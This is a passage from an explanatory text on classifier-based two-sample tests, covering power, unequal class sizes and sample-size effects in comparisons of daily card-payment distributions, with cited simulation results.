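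In the formula, the loss comes from splitting the records in half, which contributes a factor of 0.71, and from counting right and wrong guesses instead of averaging the weighted sums, which contributes a factor of 0.80. Keeping the split but averaging the sums would raise the power from 40% to about 55%.

This result applies when the covariance is known, but Kim and colleagues found the same factor when they compared two classifiers that do not require it with direct tests built from the same quantities. The loss is smaller for distributions with heavier tails, meaning more extreme values, and the factor rises from 0.56 towards 0.75 for the distributions they examined. This is probably because one huge payment can distort an average but adds only one right or wrong guess to the accuracy. Hotelling's test also loses most of its power when there are nearly as many features as records, and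 it is undefined when there are more features than records.

Kim and colleagues report that Rosenblatt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from extensive simulations. When the means of normal distributions differed, tests based on accuracy tended to have less power than versions of Hotelling's test, whether accuracy was measured on the training records or by four-fold cross-validation. Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero (2022), in *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, cite Rosenblatt's group for the explanation that accuracy is discrete, because it can take only *n* + 1 values with *n* held-out records.

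With small samples, this makes the test miss more real differences than necessary. In the earlier example with 20 held-out records, 14 correct guesses give a p-value of 0.058, so the test requires 15, and its actual false-alarm rate is only 2%. With 10,000 records, the steps are too small to matter, but the loss from ignoring the classifier's confidence remains at any sample size.

### Keeping the classifier's probabilities

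The obvious remedy is to base the test on the probabilities instead of the guesses. A rank-sum test ranks the held-out records by their estimated probability of coming from Monday and checks whether Monday's records rank higher. This is equivalent to testing whether the AUC is above 0.5. Another option is to convert each probability *p* to its logit, or log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and compare the averages for Monday's and Sunday's records.

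To see what this gains, return to the difference that the accuracy test detected 64% of the time. Suppose the only feature is normally distributed on both days with the same standard deviation, and the means are 0.05 standard deviations apart. The best rule has an accuracy of 0.51, and the AUC is 0.514. With 5,000 held-out records from each day, the three tests compare as follows:

| Statistic | Power at the 0.05 level |
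|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.64 |
| Rank-sum (AUC) | 0.79 |
| Difference in average log odds | 0.81 |

The accuracy test would need about 1.5 times as many held-out records to match the rank-sum test. Switching to the rank-sum test requires no new data and no change to the classifier.

In *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, Chen and Lei (2026) use the rank-sum statistic to check whether a classifier's probabilities are correct. They keep the features of each real record but draw a new label from the classifier's probabilities, then train a second classifier to tell the real records from the altered ones. If the probabilities are correct, the second classifier's AUC should be about 0.5.

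To avoid wasting records, Chen and Lei use cross-fitting, holding out each part of the data in turn. This raises the same problem of dependence as cross-validation, but they show that a normal approximation is still valid if the training procedure is stable, which broadly means that changing one training record has little effect on the classifier. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) also uses a cross-fitted statistic, but one based on accuracy, to test whether the target depends on the features in the same way in two datasets. It reweights the records to allow for differences in the features themselves, after which every classifier has an accuracy of ½ under the null hypothesis.

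Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, give a theoretical reason for using log odds. When both distributions are known, the most powerful test at any given false-alarm rate uses the likelihood ratio, the same quantity that gives the best possible AUC. With equal samples, this ratio equals the odds *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the true probability that the record comes from the first day. Their statistic is therefore

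*W* = average of log(*p̂* / (1 − *p̂*)) over the first day's records

where *p̂* is the classifier's estimate of *p*. A record with *p̂* = 0.8 contributes 1.39, while one with *p̂* = 0.51 contributes only 0.04. The analyst finds the threshold by shuffling the labels and retraining.

A probability of exactly 1 makes *W* infinite. Some classifiers produce such values, for example when every tree in a forest predicts the same day, so the analyst should cap the probabilities. Cai and colleagues propose a second statistic that avoids this problem, the variance of the estimated probabilities. If the days are alike, the true probability is the same for every record, so its variance is zero. *Global and local two-sample tests via regression* (Kim, Lee and Lei, 2019) also treats the comparison as a regression problem instead of relying on classification accuracy.

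Cai and colleagues prove that *W* gives the most powerful test possible in very large samples, but only if the estimated probabilities become accurate for all kinds of record at once. They call this condition "somewhat strong and artificial", and it is hard to meet with many features and a few hundred records.

Their experiments are better evidence for small samples. In one experiment, the two datasets each had 200 records and 100 features. They differed only in the shape of a single feature's distribution, which was exponential in one dataset and normal in the other. The probability test with a random forest had the most power, while the kernel test MMD failed to detect any difference. Another experiment compared 75 positive film reviews with 75 negative ones after removing the 50 most revealing words, such as "excellent" and "dull". The probability test with a random forest again did best.

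The accuracy tests used two-fold cross-validation, which trained each classifier on only half the records, so some of the gain over accuracy may come from having more training data. The best classifier also varied. A support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups) had the most power when only the correlations between features changed. Cai and colleagues write that they could always find a classifier that beat the other tests, but an analyst with one pair of days has to choose the classifier before seeing the result.

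### Comparisons with kernel tests

Lopez-Paz and Oquab's own experiments favour classifiers. In one set, they compared conference papers on different topics, such as neuroscience and deep learning, with between 138 and 394 papers in the held-out set. At the 0.01 level, a small neural network had a power of 1.00 for all five pairs of topics. The power of the standard MMD test ranged from 0.88 to 1.00, and that of a faster version from 0.24 to 0.97. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the neural network had a power of 0.997 and the standard MMD test 1.00. These tasks were easy enough that several tests came close to the maximum power, so the results give little evidence of how well the tests detect fainter differences.

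Álvarez-Ayllón and colleagues ran a harder comparison. The data came from 11 people who read a question and ten possible answers while a device tracked their eyes, and each record summarised the eye movements for one answer in 22 features. The task was to detect the difference between correct and irrelevant answers at the strict level of 0.001. They ran the classifier tests 2,000 times at each sample size and took the results for the kernel tests from an earlier paper. The power of each test was as follows:

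| Records in each sample | Newer kernel test | Block MMD | Neighbour count | C2ST, nearest neighbours | C2ST, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.826 | 0.374 | 0.973 | 0.164 | 0.079 |
| 200 | 0.998 | 0.850 | 1.000 | 0.565 | 0.349 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.644 |
| 400 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.882 |

The classifier tests detected the difference much less often than the other tests with 100 records in each sample, and slightly less often with 400. The most informative comparison is between the two tests based on nearest neighbours. The neighbour count measures how often a record's closest neighbours come from the same sample, using all the records, and sets its threshold by shuffling the sample labels. The C2ST uses neighbours to guess the labels of a held-out set and counts the correct guesses. With 100 records in each sample, the neighbour count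 detected the difference in 97% of runs and the C2ST in 16%. Since both use neighbours, much of the gap probably comes from splitting the data and reducing each neighbourhood to a single guess, although the two tests may not have used the same number of neighbours.

Hediger and colleagues found the opposite pattern when the change was in the shape of individual features' distributions. The earlier simulation, in which 20 of 200 features changed, was difficult for every test. When all 200 changed in the same way, the held-out test and hypoRF became very powerful, but the kernel tests still detected nothing with the same 300 records from each distribution.

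Kim and colleagues therefore advise using a purpose-built test when data are scarce and the analyst knows what kind of change to look for, and a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and the change is hard to specify. Most comparisons of card payments fit the second case. With 10,000 held-out payments, even the plain accuracy test detects a true accuracy of 0.52 about 99% of the time. A shop with 100 payments a day is much closer to the eye-movement experiment, and its owner would do better to shuffle the labels and use a statistic based on the classifier's probabilities.

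## When one day has more records than the other

The number of Belgian card payments varied between about 300,000 and 800,000 a day. If an analyst pools every payment from the quietest and busiest days, a classifier that ignores the features and always predicts the busier day is right for 800,000 of the 1,100,000 payments. Its accuracy is 72.7%, even if people shopped the same way on both days.

Lucas and colleagues avoided unequal numbers by drawing the same number of payments from each day, and they lost little because they had so many. Other analysts have less choice. A small shop may have 100 payments from Monday and 2,000 from Saturday, or a bank may want to compare the first hour of today with the whole of yesterday. These analysts need to know which scores depend on the class share (the fraction of the pooled records that comes from one of the two days) and how unequal numbers affect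 the classifier itself.

### Scores that depend on the class share

Take a classifier that is right for 70% of each day's payments, and change only how many payments each day supplies:

| Smaller day : larger day | Accuracy of always naming the larger day | Accuracy | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 : 8 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 1 : 9 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

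At 3:8, the classifier detects a real difference between the days but is less accurate than a rule that detects no difference. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a more extreme example, with 100 positive cases among 10,000. A model that classifies 80% of the positive cases and 95% of the negative ones correctly has an accuracy of 0.949, while a rule that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 0.990. Balanced accuracy correctly ranks the model higher, at 0.875 compared with 0.500 for the rule.

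The MCC also changes with the class share. Let *s* be the share of the pooled records that comes from the "positive" day, and *q* the share that the classifier labels positive, so that *q* = *s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × (1 − TNR). With *N* records in total, the numerator of the MCC is *N*² × *s*(1 − *s*) × (TPR + TNR − 1), and the product under the square root is *N*⁴ × *s*(1 − *s*) × *q*(1 − *q*). Dividing gives

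MCC = (TPR + TNR − 1) × √( *s*(1 − *s*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)) )

Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, gives an equivalent formula. In the 3:8 row, *s* is 0.273 and *q* is 0.409, so the MCC is 0.4 × √(0.198 / 0.242) = 0.36. The effect can be much larger. For a classifier with rates of 0.8 and 0.9, Baygin and colleagues calculate an MCC of 0.704 with equal classes and 0.074 when one case in a thousand is positive.

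Unequal numbers can also raise the MCC. In an earlier example, 10% of Sunday's payments were of a kind that never occurred on Monday, and the best classifier had an MCC of 0.23 with equal samples. The same classifier has an MCC of 0.30 if only 10% of the records are from Sunday, and 0.10 if 90% are. A matrix of MCCs computed from whole days would therefore reflect differences in volume as well as in shopping, and the clustering might group days partly by how busy they were.

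Balanced accuracy and AUC do not have this problem as long as the classifier stays the same. If one day gains more records of the same kinds, the classifier still gets the same fraction of that day's records right, and it still puts a pair with one record from each day in the right order equally often. Baygin and colleagues demonstrated this for AUC with 100 positive and 100 negative scores. When they repeated every negative score 99 times, the AUC stayed at 0.866, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

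The choice of score matters much less when both days have the same number of records. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compared scores over 231 combinations of the two rates, with classes of equal size, and found that accuracy had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with both balanced accuracy and the MCC.

### Why retraining changes the other scores too

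Usually the analyst trains the classifier on the same unequal data, and this changes the rates themselves. For each record, an ideal classifier computes

odds of the smaller day = (records from the smaller day / records from the larger day) × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio compares the smaller day with the larger. The usual cutoff of ½ means guessing the smaller day only when these odds exceed 1. At 3:8, a kind of payment must therefore be more than 8/3, or 2.67, times as common on the smaller day before the classifier will guess that day.

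In the shop chain example, no kind of payment was more than 2.5 times as common on one day as on the other. If one day had 300,000 payments and the other 800,000, the most accurate classifier would always name the larger day, whether that was Monday or Sunday. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, although the total variation distance between the days is 0.30. The MCC would be undefined, because the formula divides by zero when all guesses are the same. The software library scikit-learn returns 0 instead, so the two days would look identical in a matrix.

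Li used records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to measure the effect of retraining on models that predict who will reoffend. Li made 156 versions of the data, each with the same total size, by removing records from one group (reoffenders or non-reoffenders) and duplicating records from the other. The share of reoffenders ranged from 8% to 83%, and Li trained five types of model on each version. When reoffenders were rare, the models identified almost none of them and classified almost everyone else correctly. Balanced accuracy was highest when the groups were similar in size and dropped towards both extremes. The AUC barely changed, staying between 0.70 and 0.79 for a random forest.

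The AUC is stable because having more records from one day multiplies every record's odds of coming from that day by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But a real classifier has to learn the ranking, and it learns less when one day supplies few examples. Li's results may understate this problem because Li split the data after adding the copies. The same person could therefore appear in both the training and test sets, which makes prediction easier.

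A forest can also rank records poorly if each tree casts a single vote. When nearly every tree votes for the larger day regardless of the record, many records have tied scores, and the AUC moves towards 0.5. Averaging the trees' estimated probabilities avoids most of these ties.

### Moving the cutoff

A case with one feature shows what goes wrong and how to fix it. Suppose the larger day has 8,000 payments, half of them contactless, and the smaller day has 2,000, of which 60% are contactless:

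| Kind of payment | Larger day | Smaller day | Share from the smaller day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contactless | 4,000 | 1,200 | 0.231 |
| PIN | 4,000 | 800 | 0.167 |

Both kinds of payment come mostly from the larger day, so with a cutoff of ½ the Bayes classifier always predicts the larger day. Its accuracy is 0.8 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. More data would not help, because a classifier that estimated both shares almost perfectly from ten million payments would still predict the larger day every time.

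Hediger and colleagues prove in their first lemma that this weakness is general. When the two classes have unequal shares, no test that uses only the Bayes classifier's guesses is consistent. A test is consistent if its power approaches 100% for any real difference as the number of records grows. The proof uses a feature that is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the larger class and partly concentrated in half of that range in the smaller class.

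The undetected difference can be large. Suppose the only feature is the time of day. The larger day supplies 80% of the records, split evenly between morning and afternoon, while 95% of the smaller day's payments are in the morning. Morning payments from the larger day make up 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the pool, and those from the smaller day only 0.2 × 0.95 = 19%, so the Bayes classifier predicts the larger day every time. The total variation distance is 0.45. Since the predictions are the same as they would be for two identical days, a test based on them detects this difference no more often than it gives a false alarm.

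Their second lemma provides the remedy, which is to guess the smaller day whenever its estimated probability exceeds its class share *s*. If *f* and *g* are the probabilities of a certain kind of payment on the smaller and larger day, the rule is

*s* × *f* / (*s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *g*) > *s*

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves *f* > *g*. The rule therefore guesses the smaller day for exactly the payments that are proportionally more common on that day, as the Bayes classifier does when the days are equal in size. No other rule has a higher balanced accuracy, and TV = 2 × best balanced accuracy − 1 holds however the records are split between the two days.

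In the contactless example, the cutoff is the smaller day's class share, 0.2. The estimated probability is 0.231 for contactless payments and 0.167 for PIN payments, so the classifier now guesses the smaller day for contactless and the larger day for PIN. It is right for 60% of the smaller day's payments and 50% of the larger day's. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 0.55, which gives the correct distance, 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 52%, so training for overall accuracy does not lead to this rule.

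Hediger and colleagues use the class share of the training records as the cutoff, because taking it from the held-out records could invalidate the test. The lemma also assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. If a trained classifier's estimates are all too low, nearly all of them may fall below the class share, and the classifier will again guess the same day for almost every record. The analyst should check how often the classifier guesses each of the two days, or use the AUC, which needs no cutoff.

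The class share is the best cutoff for measuring the distance, but another cutoff may be better for detecting a difference. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) shows that for some families of distributions, the most efficient tests need a classifier that assigns very few records to one class. Raising the cutoff also helped detect a 1% change in Michel and Näf's simulation.

### A test based on each day's error rate

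Comparing accuracy against 50% doesn't work when the samples are unequal. If the record counts are in a 3:8 ratio, a classifier that always picks the larger day scores about 72.7%, which is above the threshold of about 50.8% for 10,000 held-out payments. The test would therefore report a difference every time, even between two identical days. Raising the baseline to 72.7% would prevent these false alarms, but the test would then miss differences like the one in the shop chain, where no classifier can beat the baseline.

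Hediger and colleagues instead use the average of the two days' error rates. Suppose the days have the same distribution and the classifier guesses the smaller day for a fraction *a* of all payments. It is then wrong about a fraction *a* of the larger day's payments and 1 − *a* of the smaller day's, and the average is always ½. This is true for every classifier, cutoff and class share. With held-out error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ from *n*₁ and *n*₂ records, the test statistic is

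*z* = ( (*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2 − ½ ) / ( ½ √( *e*₁(1 − *e*₁)/*n*₁ + *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)/*n*₂ ) )

If the two days have the same distribution, *z* is approximately standard normal for large samples. The test detects a difference at the 0.05 level if *z* is below −1.645.

Suppose the held-out set for the contactless example has 1,600 payments from the larger day and 400 from the smaller, and the error rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The average error is 0.45 and its standard error is 0.0138, so *z* is −3.6 and the p-value is about 0.0001. The smaller day accounts for almost 80% of the variance, although it supplies only 20% of the records.

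If the classifier gives the same answer for every record, both the numerator and the denominator are zero. The p-value should then be 1, because the classifier has detected no difference between the days. Anyone programming the test from the hypoRF paper should note that the printed algorithm gives a p-value of 0 in this case, although the decision rule in the text correctly leads to a finding of no difference.

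A permutation test is also valid with unequal samples, because shuffling the labels does not change how many records each day has. But the test cannot detect a change if the classifier always predicts the larger day, because every shuffle then has the same score as the real data and the p-value is 1.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to sample the larger day down to the size of the smaller one. Chance accuracy is then 50%, the MCC is comparable between pairs of days, and the natural cutoff is ½. This discards records, but the resulting loss for testing is limited. If the two error rates are similar, the variance of balanced accuracy is proportional to 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂, so keeping all of an unlimited larger day in the held-out set would at best halve the variance compared with equal samples. Collecting twice as many records from each day would reduce it by the same amount.

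Extra records from the larger sample can still help when data are scarce. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) used a kernel test to compare CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, with 2,031 newer photographs of the same kinds of object. The test had more power when it used more of the larger collection, even though this made the samples unequal. But a large sample on one side cannot make up for a tiny one on the other. *LOTTERY* (2026) points out that splitting a tiny sample leaves too few records for both training and testing.

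With class weights, the analyst keeps every record but counts each one from the smaller day more heavily in training. In the contactless example, a weight of 4 turns the smaller day's 1,200 contactless payments into 4,800, which is more than the larger day's 4,000. It turns the smaller day's 800 PIN payments into 3,200, which is still below 4,000. The classifier therefore makes the same guesses with a cutoff of ½ as it did without weights and a cutoff of 0.2. The two remedies are equivalent for an ideal classifier, but a real one is more likely to memorise a few records when they have large weights.

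Oversampling adds copies of the smaller day's records until the training set is balanced. The effect resembles weighting, but the copies add a risk of leakage. Unless the analyst splits the data before copying, the same payment may appear in both the training and held-out sets. Oversampling also makes a random forest's out-of-bag score unreliable, because a tree may be tested on copies of records it was trained on.

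A variant called SMOTE creates artificial records that lie between real ones. *From Imbalance to Evidence* notes that this makes little sense for text or networks. It is also awkward for card payments, because there is no midpoint between a bakery and a petrol station. The artificial records can also contain unusual values, such as an amount of 12.3471 euros. The classifier may then learn to recognise artificial records instead of the smaller day's real ones.

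Moving the cutoff takes the least work because it doesn't require discarding records, copying them or retraining the classifier. But it only changes how the analyst uses the probabilities, so it cannot help if the classifier learned little from the smaller day.

Equal samples are the best choice for most comparisons of whole days of card payments, because there are more payments than the comparison needs. If the smaller day has only a few thousand records, the analyst can train on all the records from both days, use the class share as the cutoff, and report the balanced accuracy or the AUC. If the smaller day has only about a hundred records, even this may not be enough.

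### Splitting the larger day into blocks

Guanhao Zhou and Xiufan Yu, in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, study this last situation. They first drew 100 records and between 400 and 19,900 others from the same distribution, with 200 uncorrelated features, to measure how often each test gave a false alarm. The classifier was logistic regression, half of the records were for training, and the tests used the class-wise statistic at the 0.05 level. The following table gives the false-alarm rates over 1,000 runs:

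| Larger sample | Plain test | Class weights | SMOTE | Blocks | Blocks, both halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| 900 | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.047 |
| 1,900 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 4,900 | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| 9,900 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| 19,900 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.076 | 0.068 |

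The plain test's false-alarm rate fell from about 0.05 to zero because of the problem described above. As the larger sample grew, the classifier assigned almost every record to it, so the test could hardly ever report a difference, whether or not one existed.

The last two columns are for the researchers' own method, which turns one very unequal comparison into many balanced ones. With 100 records against 9,900, it works as follows:

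1. Split each sample at random into two halves, one for training and one for testing. The training half has 50 records from the smaller sample and 4,950 from the larger.
2. Divide the 4,950 into 99 blocks of 50.
3. Train 99 classifiers, each on one block and the same 50 records from the smaller sample.
4. Test every classifier on the whole test half with the class-wise statistic, which gives 99 p-values.
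5. Combine them into one p-value.
6. Swap the training and test halves, repeat steps 2 to 5, and combine the two results.

The 99 p-values are not independent, because they share the 50 training records and the test half, so multiplying them as if they were would greatly exaggerate the evidence. But the assignment to blocks is random, so the order of the p-values carries no information, and Zhou and Yu use a combination rule that requires only this, not independence. The rule is cautious. If all 99 p-values were the same, the combined p-value would be about eight times as large.

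The final p-value is three times the smaller of the two combined p-values or 1.5 times the larger, whichever is lower. The method therefore reports a difference at the 0.05 level only if either half gives a p-value below about 0.017 or both halves give p-values below about 0.033.

This comparison requires training 198 classifiers, which is fast with logistic regression but slow with a neural network. For networks, the researchers therefore train the inner layers once per half and refit only the final layer for each block.

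They also tested it on records of Bitcoin transactions. Each record was a small network of payments between groups of addresses, which the dataset labels as lawful or suspicious depending on who owned the addresses at either end. The table gives the power to distinguish 100 suspicious networks from various numbers of lawful ones:

| Lawful networks | Plain test | Class weights | Copying | Kernel test | Blocks, both halves |
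|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.304 | 0.297 | 0.444 |
| 900 | 0.014 | 0.390 | 0.494 | 0.343 | 0.556 |
| 1,900 | 0.035 | 0.427 | 0.615 | 0.369 | 0.767 |
| 4,900 | 0.030 | 0.475 | 0.586 | 0.376 | 0.894 |
| 9,900 | 0.016 | 0.392 | 0.525 | 0.388 | 0.912 |

Collecting more lawful networks made the difference harder to detect with the plain test but much easier to detect with blocks. Part of the improvement with blocks came from using both halves, but even with a single half, the power with 9,900 lawful networks was 0.791, compared with 0.525 for copying.

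A much smaller imbalance can also reduce the test's power. In one setting of a simulation with 100 artificial networks of one kind and 200 of another, the plain test had a power of 0.112, compared with 0.222 with class weights and 0.715 with the block method.

The block method can give too many false alarms when one sample is much larger than the other. In the first table, its false-alarm rate rose to 0.068 with 19,900 records in the larger sample, or 0.076 without the swap, and chance would explain a deviation of only about 0.014. The proof of validity assumes that the logarithm of the number of blocks is small compared with the cube root of the size of the smaller test sample. With 199 blocks and 50 test records, the logarithm is 5.3 and the cube root is 3.7, so the excess is not surprising. It did not appear in the Bitcoin data, where the false-alarm rate with both halves was never above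 0.045.

*From Imbalance to Evidence* also does not report results for the simplest remedies, such as moving the cutoff or using a rank-sum test on the probabilities, so its method's advantage over a well-chosen simple one may be smaller than it appears in the tables. An analyst worried about false alarms could average each test record's estimated probability over all the blocks, compute one AUC, and find its p-value with a half-permutation test, which is valid at any ratio of records between the two days.

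### A change in volume is also a change

Balancing removes the number of payments from the comparison. If every kind of payment grows by the same factor from one day to the next, the distribution is the same and the domain classifier should score at chance. The fraud team would still notice the increase. A model that flags one payment in a thousand produces 300 alerts on a day with 300,000 payments and 800 on a day with 800,000, and the same number of investigators has to review them.

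Ignoring volume can also lead to a wrong explanation of a high score. Suppose people make 200,000 grocery payments on each day, while all other payments fall from 600,000 to 100,000. Groceries rise from 25% of payments to 67%. A classifier trained on equal samples from the two days will learn to assign grocery payments to the second day, and if its only feature is whether a payment is for groceries, its best accuracy is 71%. The distribution changed because people made fewer other payments, not because they made more grocery payments, and the counts are needed to tell these explanations apart.

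The analyst should therefore record the total number of payments next to each score, along with the counts for the main kinds of payment. A standard test for a difference between two counts is of little use here. If 800,000 payments occurred independently at a constant rate, chance would change the total by only about 900, but real totals vary far more from day to day. Comparing a Tuesday's total with those of previous Tuesdays gives a more realistic idea of what is normal.

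## How the number of records changes the score

Comparing the same two days again with ten times as many payments will usually give a higher score and a much smaller p-value. The score rises because the classifier has more examples to learn from, and the p-value falls mainly because there are more held-out payments to test it on. In a matrix of days, if the number of payments varies from pair to pair, both effects can look like differences in shopping.

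### More training records raise the score

For Fisher's linear discriminant, the classifier that guesses the day from a weighted sum of the features, a formula gives the size of the effect. The 2016 version of the paper by Kim and colleagues uses it in this form:

error = Φ( −(*D*/2) / √(1 + 2*d*/(*nD*²)) )

*n* is the number of training records from each day, *d* is the number of features, and *D* is the gap between the two days' average records, measured in standard deviations after allowing for correlations between features. The formula assumes that the features are normally distributed with the same known covariances on both days, and it is exact only in the limit where *n* and *d* grow in proportion.

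The square root comes from errors in the estimated averages. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The classifier estimates the gap in each feature by subtracting one day's average over *n* records from the other's, with an error of variance 2/*n*. Over *d* features, the squared errors add up to about 2*d*/*n*, while the true squared gaps add up to *D*². The ratio of noise to signal is 2*d*/(*nD*²). The noise makes the feature weights slightly wrong, so the weighted sum separates the days less well than it would with the best weights.

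With 50 features and *D* = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Training records per day | Noise relative to signal | Accuracy | 2 × accuracy − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.557 | 0.115 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.590 | 0.181 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.598 | 0.196 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.599 | 0.197 |

The last row is the true total variation distance. The other scores are lower bounds on it, and with 200 records the bound is only slightly more than half the true distance.

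Measuring a small difference takes many more records than measuring a large one. Getting the score within about 5% of the true distance takes roughly 20*d*/*D*² training records per day, which is 4,000 in this example but 100,000 if *D* is 0.1. A small training set therefore lowers the score by a larger fraction when the true distance is small. Reducing *D* from 0.5 to 0.25 halves the true distance, from 0.197 to 0.099, but with 200 records per day it cuts the score by about 70%, from 0.115 to 0.033.

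Other classifiers have the same problem. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) fitted a single normal distribution to data from a mixture of several, then trained a neural network to tell the two apart. The best possible accuracy was 0.65, but with too few records the network scored 0.5, the score expected for identical distributions. They also made another comparison of a mixture with a single normal distribution, using sample sizes from 50 to 4,000. The score was close to 0.5 with 50 records and had stabilised by 1,000. Fewer records were enough to detect a shift of one standard deviation in one of ten features.

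Suppose busy days have 25,000 payments and quiet days have 250. The analyst cuts the larger day in each pair to the size of the smaller and trains on 80% of what remains. If every two days are truly 0.197 apart, with 50 features and *D* = 0.5 as before, two busy days will score 0.196 on average, while any pair that includes a quiet day will average 0.115. In the matrix, quiet days will therefore look closer to each other and to busy days than busy days do to one another. If the quiet days are all Sundays, a clustering algorithm may well group them together, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that Sunday payments are unusually alike.

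Lucas and colleagues avoided this by training on 20,000 payments from every day.

### More held-out records make small differences significant

Now suppose the classifier stays the same and labels 51% of the held-out records correctly, whatever their number. The binomial test described earlier gives:

| Held-out records | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.479 to 0.541 | 0.27 |
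| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.500 to 0.520 | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 0.51 | 0.507 to 0.513 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

The estimated distance between the days is 0.02 in every row, but the result is not significant with 1,000 records, significant with 10,000 and highly significant with 100,000.

For this reason, a p-value should not be used as a distance. It can even rank two pairs of days in the wrong order. A classifier that gets 60 of 100 held-out records right has a p-value of 0.028. By p-value, that pair would seem far more alike than the pair in the last row, although its estimated distance is ten times as large. Using the same number of held-out records for every pair prevents such reversals but leaves two other problems. If two days are identical, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a matrix of identical days would show a wide range of values. And with 10,000 held-out payments,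 accuracies of 0.56 and 0.65 both have p-values that are practically zero.

The number of records needed to reach significance is a better measure. *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances* (Hagen and Jackson, 2023) used it to rank the effects of production settings on plutonium oxide particles. An earlier classifier had guessed the settings from microscope images, with an accuracy of 98.0% for the order of adding the ingredients, 94.1% for the form of the oxalic acid and 88.8% for the temperature. By the paper's formula, these accuracies become significant with about 13, 16 and 22 images. The ranking depends only on accuracy, so it does not change with the number of images available.

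Their criterion is strict because it requires the confidence interval around the accuracy to lie entirely above the interval around chance. An accuracy of 0.51 would need about 38,000 records to meet this criterion, but only about 6,800 to pass the ordinary one-sided test at the 0.05 level.

### Scores from small samples

Neuroscientists have studied the effect of small samples closely because brain scans are expensive. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, collected 642 studies that predicted a diagnosis or a mental state from brain images, and found a median of 89 records per study. With 100 held-out records and a true accuracy of 75%, the measured accuracy falls within 7 percentage points of the true value nine times out of ten, if binomial sampling is the only source of error. The errors were larger on real brain data, where about one cross-validated accuracy in twenty was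 at least 10 points too high and about one in twenty was at least 10 points too low. Varoquaux attributes the larger errors partly to correlated records, such as several scans of the same person.

Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, separated the effects of training and test size. They had scans of 934 people with depression and 934 without, and a linear classifier trained on the full dataset was right for 61% of people. They then drew 1,000 small samples of each size, varying the training set, the test set or both:

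| What varied | Accuracy with 20 people | Accuracy with 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Both, with leave-one-out testing | 10% to 95% (SD 15) | 35% to 81% (SD 6) |
| Training set, tested on 300 people | 32% to 69% (SD 7) | 51% to 70% (SD 3) |
| Test set, with one well-trained classifier | 35% to 95% (SD 10) | 51% to 79% (SD 4) |

SD is the standard deviation in percentage points. Small training sets produced some poor classifiers but no accuracy above 70%. The highest accuracies came from small test sets, where a classifier with a true accuracy of about 61% could score 95% by chance.

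High scores also occur when the two classes don't differ. Discover's *Machine Learning* describes how Combrisson and Jerbi generated random "brain activity", split it arbitrarily into two classes and trained three common classifiers on it. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* reports that accuracies on small datasets reached 70%.

Trying several methods makes this worse. Varoquaux swapped the labels in half the sessions of a brain-imaging experiment, so that no classifier should have beaten chance, then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and preprocessing. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but the best reached 71% with only four.

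The AUC can also differ from 0.5 by chance in small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with batches drawn from an unchanging dataset of adult incomes, and used logistic regression to compare each batch with a fixed reference set. With 50 records a day, the AUC was at least 0.6 on an average of 3 days out of 30. With 200 a day, the average was 0.4 days, and with 350 or more the AUC never reached 0.6. An AUC of 0.6 is therefore strong evidence of change for a shop with 500 payments a day but weak evidence for one with 50.

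### Scores below chance

*Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (2016) reports that when samples and differences are both small, cross-validated accuracy has a lopsided distribution and can fall considerably below the 50% expected by chance.

One cause is that the training and held-out records come from the same limited sample. Suppose an analyst has 100 payments from each day, and both sets average exactly 30 euros. If Monday's training payments average more than Sunday's, Monday's held-out payments must average less than Sunday's. A classifier that has learned to label larger payments as Monday's will then tend to be wrong on the held-out payments. This can happen in every fold, so averaging over folds does not remove it.

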